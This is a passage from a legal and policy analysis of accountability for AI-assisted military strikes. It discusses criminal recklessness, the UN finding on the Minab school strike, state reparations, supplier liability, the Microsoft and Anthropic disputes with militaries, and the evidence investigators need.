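The argument for including recklessness is that a test limited to intent would let commanders avoid liability by discouraging checks, since they would then seldom know that a particular target was civilian. The argument against is that almost every attack carries some risk to civilians, and judges who know how it ended may overestimate how obvious the risk was. The requirement that a risk be "unjustified" partly answers this objection. Suppose 2% of unreviewed records describe buildings that have become civilian. Running that risk may be justified to stop a missile launch, but probably not to save ten minutes when the target is a fixed building. Even in the second case,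 a court could doubt that 2% is "substantial" for a single strike.

### Four people behind one strike

Suppose an army bombs a clinic, killing 12 patients. Its target database lists the building as a militia's barracks, but the militia left three years ago. A program combines old records with phone data and sends every site that scores above a threshold to a reviewer. Tests show that 5% of these sites are civilian. The commander has demanded 400 targets a day from a single reviewer on an eight-hour shift, which leaves just over a minute for each. The table applies the two tests to four people involved.

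| Person | What they knew | What they did not know | Rome Statute intent | Recklessness under Galić |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who left the record stale | The record was a year overdue for review | That the militia had left, or that a strike was planned | Not met | Probably not met |
| Engineer who set the threshold | About 5% of the listed sites would be civilian | Which ones, or that each would get only a minute's review | Not met | Probably not met |
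| Reviewer who approved in a minute | The file had no recent image, and there was no time to request one | That the building was a clinic | Not met | Arguable |
| Commander who set the pace | The 5% error rate and the one-minute reviews | Which sites were civilian | Probably not met | Probably met, if nothing justified the pace |

The analyst had many records overdue for review and expected someone to check this one again before any attack. That may be neglect of duty, but it is very different from accepting that patients might die. The case would be more serious if the analyst had marked the record as reviewed without looking at it, because later staff would have relied on the false review date.

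The engineer's threshold was reasonable for a list of places to investigate. If the engineer learned that the army was bombing sites on the list with almost no investigation, and then lowered the threshold to supply more sites, a prosecutor could allege that the engineer had assisted a crime. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists must generally act for the purpose of making the crime easier. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only knowledge. Under either test, someone else must have committed a crime.

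The reviewer is the hardest case. Knowing that a check is superficial isn't the same as knowing that this building may be a clinic, so whether the reviewer had a guilty mind could depend on how the screen was designed. If it showed a warning such as "use unconfirmed for six years", approving the strike would look much more like recklessness. If it showed a confident summary and hid the record's age, the reviewer could credibly say that nothing had raised a doubt.

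The commander did not know about the clinic but knew roughly how many mistakes to expect. Even if the reviewer caught half of the errors, about ten civilian sites a day would pass review. If the errors were independent, the chance of a day when no civilian site passed would be about one in 25,000. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to virtual certainty, and that the commander therefore knowingly directed attacks at civilian sites.

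The defence would reply that every commander in a long war knows some strikes will hit the wrong place, so treating that knowledge as intent would make fighting any long war a crime. The prosecutor could point out that this commander could have avoided many of the errors by slowing down. That is a good argument for recklessness, which depends on whether a risk was justified, but the test under Article 30 is what the commander knew and meant to do. No court appears to have decided whether a known error rate can amount to intent. The issue could arise in Gaza, where officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's markings were wrong.

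Whether the commander was reckless would depend on the reason for the pace. The risk might have been justified if the militia was about to launch rockets from many of the sites, but not if the aim was to report more targets.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility appears to avoid the problem of intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent because it covers commanders who failed to find out.

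But command responsibility requires that subordinates have committed a crime. On the facts in the table, the ICC could not convict the commander on this basis, because the analyst, the engineer and the reviewer all lacked intent. A court that accepted recklessness might find that the reviewer had committed a crime, and could then consider what the commander should have known. A program cannot be the guilty subordinate, since it has no criminal intent and no court can try it. The doctrine would apply more readily if a unit knowingly approved civilian targets and its commander ignored complaints.

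Prosecutors must prove more against civilian leaders, such as a minister who presses the army for more targets, than against military commanders. They must show that the leader knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

A commander can be acquitted even when subordinates clearly committed crimes. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, over murders and rapes by his militia in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly assessed what he could have done from another country.

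A commander can also be directly guilty, because Article 25 covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. A commander who knew the building was a clinic and sent the file to an unsuspecting reviewer would therefore be guilty of the attack.

### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the Minab strike met the recklessness test. The UN Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. Its three independent members drew on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and munitions analysis for their report, numbered A/HRC/63/61. The main steps in their reasoning were:

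1. A US missile hit the school, which was "the intended point of impact", as quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The damage did not come from a stray missile or a strike on the base next door.
2. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school.
3. The United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective, a finding reported by Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.
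4. The failure went beyond negligence. The United States knew of a "substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).
5. The United States therefore acted "wilfully". Paragraph 126 finds reasonable grounds to believe that it committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The evidence for the first three steps is strong. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. This is accurate in that American forces aimed the missile at the building it hit, but that does not prove anyone knew it was a school.

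The fourth step is weaker because it depends on what people knew. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, and an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed. A state's agencies can hold both pieces of information between them, but a prosecutor cannot combine what two people knew to prove that one of them had a guilty mind. No public evidence shows that any one person knew of a serious risk at this building and approved the strike anyway.

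Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a stronger view. It accepts that failed precautions are not a crime in themselves, but treats gross failures as possible evidence of intent or recklessness. It argues that the failures at Minab were so apparent that those responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. This argument is persuasive when applied to anyone who saw recent images or a specific warning, but less so for an officer who received only coordinates and a naval label. More than 100 US-based legal experts were more cautious in an April statement quoted by Kumar, saying that the strike probably violated IHL and could also be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged.

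### The replies to the finding

An Opinio Juris post called the mission's war crimes analysis "unconvincing" two days after the report came out, although its author had repeatedly described the American and Israeli attack on Iran as aggression and had no doubt that both countries had committed war crimes during it. Rona makes the milder criticism that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

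Part of the disagreement is about law. If war crimes require intent, the mission's finding of recklessness is not enough, even if every fact in the report is correct. The word "indiscriminate" is also open to dispute. Additional Protocol I counts attacks "not directed at a specific military objective" as indiscriminate. The Minab strike fits those words because the school was not a military objective. But the term usually describes firing into an area without choosing a proper target, and US forces had chosen the building that these missiles hit.

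The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, although ICC judges have accepted that such an attack can sometimes amount to an attack on civilians. The Protocol's grave breach covers indiscriminate attacks launched by people who know the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. Planners who expected an empty naval building would not have known that, so the mission's finding depends on a broader crime under customary law.

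Another legal question is whether "the US" can act recklessly at all, since criminal courts convict individuals. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 18 November 2026) considers US accountability for the strike under IHL, which does not depend on convicting an officer.

The factual disputes concern what American staff saw and knew. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University website, argues that the wall around the building did not show that it was a school, because armies also build walls to protect command headquarters inside their bases. This is a fair point about the wall, but the painted playground and the school's website were much clearer evidence. For a criminal case, the important fact is whether anyone involved in the strike had seen them.

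Ynetnews, carrying a Reuters story, also says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Other accounts of the report emphasise outdated intelligence and do not mention a commander. If the claim is right, planners may have had a recent reason to choose the building, which would complicate the explanation that it came straight from an old list. The intelligence could help the defence by suggesting that planners acted on an honest belief and had a reason to act quickly. But it would also have given staff a reason to look at the building again, so it could make their failure harder to excuse. The original intelligence report would help settle this.

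The US government publicly dismissed the findings without addressing the law or the evidence. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Lotz reports that the mission had asked for information and meetings but received no response. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody did that on purpose". If true, that would rebut an accusation of deliberate attack but not one of recklessness.

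The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The published evidence justifies a criminal investigation of the people who approved the strike, especially anyone who overrode a warning. It does not yet show that any particular person was reckless.

### Which courts could act

The ICC can normally try a crime only if it took place in a member state or the accused is a member state's national. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member. The Security Council could refer the situation to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over past events by declaration, but that would expose its own officials to investigation, and the same UN report accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity.

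The ICC may have a narrower route to jurisdiction if part of the conduct took place in a member state. In 2018 its judges held that the court could act over the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because they had crossed into Bangladesh, a member. Targeting staff may work in several countries, so a prosecutor could try to apply the same reasoning to decisions made at a base in a member state. No public evidence shows that decisions about the Minab strike were made at such a base, and the argument would be new for an air strike.

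The ICC has a better basis for jurisdiction in Gaza because Palestine joined the court in 2015, though Israel disputes that jurisdiction. The court's 2024 warrants for Prime Minister Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant mainly concern starvation and the denial of aid. Afghanistan is also a member, but in 2021 the prosecutor set aside the part of the Afghan investigation that concerned Americans, to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State.

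By the end of 2025 the United States had also imposed sanctions on 11 ICC judges and prosecutors over such cases, freezing any US assets they hold and restricting dealings with them. The sanctions do not remove the court's legal powers, but they can discourage banks, technology companies and other suppliers from working with its officials.

Courts in other countries could act under universal jurisdiction, which allows a state to try some grave crimes wherever they took place. German criminal law may cover more cases than the ICC's because it generally treats consciously accepting a possible result as a form of intent. Prosecutors would need evidence from American files and usually a suspect they could arrest. Iranian courts have jurisdiction over deaths in Iran but face the same obstacles, and other governments would have little confidence in a trial there.

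That leaves American courts as the most practical forum. The US War Crimes Act of 1996 allows federal prosecutors to charge some war crimes, but they did not use it until 2023, when they charged four Russian-affiliated soldiers. The military usually charges its own members under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors must rely on ordinary offences such as murder and manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, says these offences are a poor fit for targeting cases.

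Article 92 of the military code, which punishes neglect of duty, fits better. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), considers it more realistic than a war crimes charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer intended to hit a school. The charge could apply to the analyst in the clinic example, and perhaps to the reviewer. However, a conviction for poor performance of a duty understates the killing of patients or schoolchildren. It might also punish junior staff but not the commander whose order made careful work impossible.

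Military commanders decide whether to bring most such charges, and the president can pardon anyone convicted. In 2019, Trump pardoned two army officers over killings in Afghanistan, including one who had not yet been tried.

### Whether AI creates a new responsibility gap

The gap in criminal law predates AI. The strikes at Al-Jinah and Kunduz killed civilians but led to no war crimes conviction, and neither depended on targeting software. A person who makes an honest mistake lacks intent, whether the false information came from a map, an informant or a program.

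AI can widen this gap. It can divide knowledge among more people, as in the clinic example, where the engineer knew the error rate and the analyst knew the record was old. It can also make a false belief more credible, because a reviewer can point to a score from a tested system. Faster targeting without more checking produces more of the mistakes that criminal law does not cover.

The strongest case for calling the accountability gap new is an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as a software update that makes a program mistake ambulances for military lorries. But equipment has long failed unexpectedly and caused accidents, and courts do not usually treat an unforeseeable fault as a crime. With decision support, a person can still look at the image before attacking. If the army gave that person no time to look, the problem is again a human decision about pace. An autonomous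 weapon would come closer to creating a new gap, because nobody reviews the individual target.

Software can make some people easier to prosecute. A commander who has received a test report showing a 5% error rate cannot easily claim ignorance of the risk, whereas earlier commanders relied on informants whose accuracy nobody had measured. A stored log may also record that a reviewer dismissed a warning. So AI probably makes the people who handle individual files, who were already hard to hold accountable, even harder to hold accountable. But it could make senior commanders easier to hold accountable if courts accept recklessness as sufficient for a war crime and can obtain the records.

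This gives armies an incentive not to test their software, because commanders can then more easily say that they did not know how often it was wrong. Failing to test may breach the duty to take feasible precautions, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a particular commander knew enough about the danger to be reckless.

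## What states and companies owe for wrongful strikes

A state that breaks an international obligation has to repair the harm, even if none of its people committed a crime. A claim over the Minab school strike would usually not require proof of what any one officer knew or intended.

### From strike to reparation

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard statement of the rules. Its articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but courts treat the most important ones as customary law. A claim over a strike has three steps:

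1. The claimant shows that the strike was an act of the state. Article 4 covers the conduct of every state organ, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, the state also answers for soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
2. The claimant shows a breach. The conduct must have fallen short of an international obligation, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.
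3. The state must then repair the harm. Article 31 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires full reparation for both material and moral damage.

The wartime version of the rule, in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*, makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States never joined the Protocol, but *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces* (Kalshoven, 1991) traces Article 91 to the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States did join.

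Using software does not remove the state's responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a military command fields an autonomous cyber weapon, Article 4 already makes the weapon's actions the state's, whoever or whatever carried them out. Some writers rely instead on Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control, but that would only make the claim harder to prove. Attribution is even easier for decision-support systems, because an officer approves the strike.

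The Minab strike is easy to attribute to the United States because the Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command are both organs of the state. Iran would have to show that the United States breached its duty to verify the target. It would also have to show that the breach caused the deaths, which it probably could.

A state can also owe reparation because the war itself was unlawful. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm from its unlawful intervention and other violations. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission paid about $52 billion, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue, and its rules covered losses from military operations by either side. Under the commission's approach, if the war was unlawful, the United States could owe reparation for Minab even if its staff had checked the target perfectly.

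Iran has no obvious court in which to bring either claim. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and in 2018 it announced it was ending the treaty Iran had used for several later cases. The Security Council could set up another commission like the one for Kuwait, but the United States could veto it.

Even a successful claim might not help the families directly. According to the ICRC, most writers and court decisions hold that a state owes compensation to the injured state and that individual victims have no right to it. The families in Minab would therefore depend on the Iranian government to bring the claim and pass on the money.

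### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach

Suppose an army confirms from two independent sources that a warehouse holds rockets, and checks a new image on the morning of the attack. An hour before the bomb lands, the enemy drives the last rockets away and families move in to shelter. The army has done everything feasible and has still bombed a civilian building.

On Orenstein's objective view, the army has broken IHL. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of fault, so the test is whether the conduct matched the obligation, even if the army was honestly mistaken about what the building was. This view also places the loss on the party that chose to use force instead of on the people under the strike.

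The United States and other supporters of a "reasonable belief" test answer that the obligation itself depends on what the attacker could know. The Protocol bans making civilians "the object of attack", which suggests a decision to attack them, and it requires only feasible precautions. That limit would matter much less if every error were a breach. The "reasonable belief" test seems to fit the text better, though it leaves the families in the warehouse with no claim under IHL.

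An attacker who skips a feasible check breaks the duty to take precautions on either view, so the dispute affects fewer strikes than it may seem to. In 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. In 2004 a claims commission set up by the two countries found that Eritrea had not deliberately targeted civilians, but held it liable for not taking all feasible precautions. A claim over Minab could follow the same reasoning without settling what counts as a reasonable mistake.

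The dispute would matter more if targeting software became very accurate. Suppose better software and checks cut an army's mistaken strikes from 100 a year to 20, and nearly all of those 20 happen even though the army made every feasible check. Far fewer people would die by mistake, but on the "reasonable belief" view, hardly any of the victims' families would have a claim.

### Liability without fault

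Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate IHL without anyone having the intent that a war crime requires. Crootof argued that the state using the weapon should then pay compensation, as a wrongdoer does for a tort (a civil wrong). In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

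The broader version would cover the warehouse, and the families would not have to show whether software, a bad map or a tired analyst was to blame. It would also give armies a financial reason to prevent mistakes, but only if the payments were large. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes, and checking each target against a new image costs $2,000, or $2 million in all. The checks would prevent two mistaken strikes that would kill 20 civilians in total. If the army pays $6,000 per death, the checks save it $120,000 in compensation, far less than they cost. At $500,000 per death, they save it $10 million.

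One objection is that a rich state could treat compensation as the price of killing civilians. Crootof's proposal would leave criminal law in place, so payment would not excuse a deliberate attack. A harder problem is that a country defending itself against invasion would have to pay for lawful attacks on the invader's troops in its own towns. A scheme could reduce that burden by making an aggressor pay for harm from both sides, as the Kuwait commission did, but only after someone decided who the aggressor was. It would also need the consent of the states that carry out the most air strikes, which have little reason to agree.

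### Why victims seldom recover

People harmed by a strike can try to sue in their own country, but foreign states are generally immune there. Italian courts allowed victims of German forces in the Second World War to claim compensation from Germany, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that this violated Germany's immunity, even though the acts were serious crimes. An Iranian court could rule for the Minab families, but American courts would be very unlikely to enforce the judgment.

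Suing in the United States is also difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims that arise from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. The Foreign Claims Act allows the military to pay for damage it causes abroad, but not for damage from combat.

Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued both the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court relied on the combatant-activities exception to reject all the claims. It reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would indirectly create one. The case may be the closest precedent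 for a claim against the makers of targeting software.

American courts also refuse to decide "political questions", which they consider the business of the president and Congress. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that judges could not review whether the attack was justified. The court gave similar reasons in 2017 when it dismissed a claim by the bin Ali Jaber family, who had lost two relatives in a 2012 drone strike in Yemen.

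In 2016, Germany's highest civil court rejected claims over Colonel Klein's 2009 strike on the fuel tankers, holding that the country's law on compensation for officials' wrongs did not cover military operations abroad. In 2022, however, a Dutch court held the Netherlands liable for bombing a family's compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. The claim was possible because the court required the state, which held the targeting information, to explain its decision.

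Governments do pay after some mistaken strikes, usually without accepting that they have to:

| Attack | Payment |
|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | The United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | The United States paid $4.5 million for the three dead and the injured |
| Fuel tankers near Kunduz, 2009 | Germany paid $5,000 per family |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | The United States paid $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury |

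The payment for the airliner was about $249,000 per person, about 40 times the sum for a death at the hospital. Iran had a case pending at the International Court of Justice, and China was a major power whose embassy the United States had destroyed. The Afghan families had no comparable backing. Small, quick payments can still help with funeral or hospital bills, but the amounts seem to reflect the bargaining power of the victim's government more than the victim's loss or the attacker's fault.

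### Partners that supply intelligence or bases

A state that helps another commit a wrongful strike can be responsible too. Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility applies only if the helper knew the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also have been unlawful if the helper had committed it. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that each case also depends on whether the helper intended to assist the wrongful conduct. An ally that shares satellite images for a joint target list may not know which targets the images support or how anyone checked those targets.

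In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had dropped the bomb itself, so the difficult issue was how far it could rely on American intelligence. A commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied on it too heavily and had lacked the information to assess for themselves the danger to civilians. It also found that the defence ministry had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information.

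The commission was not a court, so its report did not make the state liable. The government had earlier paid for rebuilding projects in Hawija but had refused individual compensation. The findings did not concern AI, but an officer who receives a casualty estimate from an ally's software, without the data behind it, is in much the same position as the Dutch were.

Members of the bin Ali Jaber family argued before Germany's Constitutional Court that Germany had to do more to stop unlawful American drone strikes, because the United States relayed signals for its drones through its air base at Ramstein. In July 2025, the court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state. The duty arises only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate international law.

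The family lost because the court did not find a serious risk of systematic violations. The court did not decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection, and it allowed the German government to accept defensible American legal positions. The ruling did not depend on the use of AI. The test could still apply if an ally's targeting software repeatedly produced unlawful strikes through a German base, but one mistaken strike would not meet it.

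### What suppliers answer for

Sari and Evans explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026) that companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions and so are not directly bound by the duty to respect them. No international rule generally requires a company to design only systems that armies can use lawfully. The law still affects companies in other ways. In Britain, it is a crime to help someone commit a grave breach of the Conventions, and the government must refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for serious violations. If a company acts on a state's instructions or under its control, its conduct also counts as the state's.

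A supplier, like the engineer in the clinic example, can be complicit only if someone else committed a crime. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. General-purpose software has many lawful uses, so it is harder to prove that its supplier knew about a particular crime. If the officers who approved a strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the supplier to have assisted.

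A product liability claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone committed a crime. A program that labelled ambulances as military lorries might well be defective, but software that correctly displayed the Minab building's false naval label might not be, unless its makers should have built in a warning about old records. American contractors also have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Even a claimant who proved a defect could lose under *Koohi*.

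A new European Union directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes some defects easier to prove, but families in a war zone would still need evidence of which program contributed to the strike and a court with jurisdiction.

### Microsoft's restriction of services

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Sources said the unit had used the calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it announced it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It said its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians and it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting.

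This shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army during a war. But Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the project, and it based the decision on its own business records because it did not look at the customer's content. Its other work with the Israeli military continued. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The restriction did not compensate anyone harmed by earlier strikes.

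### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has been fighting the US government over whether it may keep such terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. The Pentagon's version of Claude came with a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

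On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When the company refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hours before the war with Iran began, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

The Pentagon maintains that elected leaders and the military decide how to use lawful tools, and that a supplier must not have a veto. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also warned that the company could alter or disable Claude during an operation. The Pentagon denied wanting to do what the two limits prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human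 involvement, DW reported.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. It also said that operational decisions were the military's role and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The courts have so far reached opposite results on two parallel designations, made under different laws:

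- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the procurement law. She found no dispute that Anthropic was unable to access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

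The California ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

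Neither outcome would change much for people harmed by a strike like Minab. The disputed limits concern autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, so they would not ordinarily prevent the military from using Claude to help find targets abroad when a person then approves the targets.

### What contract terms can do for victims

A supplier can prevent some harm through its contract by prohibiting uses for which its software is unreliable, requiring tests in realistic conditions, or reserving the right to withdraw. It can also tell the customer in writing where the software tends to fail, so that a commander cannot easily claim not to have known.

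But the supplier may never learn that the customer has broken the terms. Judge Lin described Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon as "purely contractual" because the company had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can often find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

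Such terms usually don't give victims a claim either. If an army breaks them, the supplier can end the service or sue, but a bereaved family is not a party to the contract. The parties could change this by giving victims an enforceable right to compensation, or by paying into a fund for them. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has announced such a term. The state's duties under IHL remain the same whatever the contract permits, so the Minab families' claim would still be against the United States, and Iran would most likely have to bring it.

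## Who can find out what happened after a strike

Courts, legislators and families need evidence to hold anyone to account, and after an air strike the attacker has most of it. In the Minab strike, the military's records are the main evidence of what the people who approved it knew.

### The facts an investigator needs

Suppose an investigator wants to know who was responsible for the deaths of the four traders at the cold store. These are the main facts to look for:

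| Fact | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The target record, its date and every change to it | Whether anyone neglected a review, or altered the record after the strike |
| The data behind the recommendation | Whether the phone records, translation and images were accurate, and who supplied them |
| The version of each program | How the army had tested it, and whether an update had introduced a fault |
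| The score and the threshold | Whether the driver was a borderline case, and who decided that such a score was enough |
| The warnings on the screen | Whether the reviewer had a reason to doubt the file |
| What the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence or only at the summary |
| Any objections | Whether someone noticed the problem, and who overruled them |
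| Who approved the strike, and under what orders | Whether the commander knew of the risk, and who set the pace |

The same facts can clear people, such as a reviewer whose screen did not show how old the images were. The investigator should then question whoever designed the screen.

Many of these facts survive only if someone decided before the strike to have the software store them. An investigator can interview a reviewer months later but can't recover a score that the platform never saved.

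### Missing logs, opaque models and classification

Missing logs probably hinder investigators the most. Suppose the army updates its scoring program every week. An investigator reruns the driver's data two months later, and the new version gives a score of 62, below the threshold of 70. The original score could have been 95, or it could have been 71, which should have prompted more checking. Without a log, nobody can tell what score the analyst saw. An analyst who corrects the cold store's record after the strike may also erase the entry that misled everyone, unless the database keeps old versions.

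Even good logs can't show whether the analyst read the translation, only that the analyst had it open for six minutes.

Even with complete logs, an investigator may not understand why a program gave the driver a high score. But anyone with the same version of the program and the same data can change the data and see how the score changes. If removing the nights the phone spent at the cold store lowers the score from 84 to 41, those nights mattered a great deal. Language models are harder to test because the same model can give different answers to the same question, so the investigator needs the original question and answer. Asking the model afterwards for its reasons would produce a plausible explanation, but it might have little to do with how the model produced the first answer.

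*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that reviewers need to inspect the data trail before a strike. Investigators need the same trail afterwards. A platform could meet both needs by showing the trail to reviewers and saving it for investigators.

Classification keeps evidence from people who could use it, sometimes even within the military. According to sources cited in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, only a handful of officers could see the interviews from the Minab inquiry. The sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

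Militaries sometimes keep the strike itself secret. In November, officials told NBC News that the United States and Iran were attacking each other nearly every day and that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its recent strikes (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*). A family whose house is hit in such a campaign first has to prove who carried out the strike.

### The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab

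Within a week of the strike on the Iranian school, US military analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the US was probably responsible. By 11 March the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026).

Officials told Reuters that the inquiry was a "15-6", named after Army Regulation 15-6, which governs such inquiries. A senior authority appoints an officer to collect evidence, take statements and report what most likely happened. The officer can recommend discipline or new procedures but cannot convict anyone. The authority that approves the report may accept, change or reject its findings. The officer generally cannot subpoena outsiders, so could not force an engineer at Palantir or Anthropic to testify.

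The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it did not name. That provided some independence. But in April the general submitted the findings to Central Command, which had carried out the strike, and Central Command then kept them.

Officials have since given several accounts of when the public might see the report:

- On 19 May Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)).
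- In June President Trump said a report could come out as early as the next day. The same NBC News story, republished as Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, warned that the military might classify the findings.
- In July Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."
- On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. It had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarised the story.

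The Bloomberg account is the latest detailed one of the report's status. It gives no security reason for choosing a date after the election.

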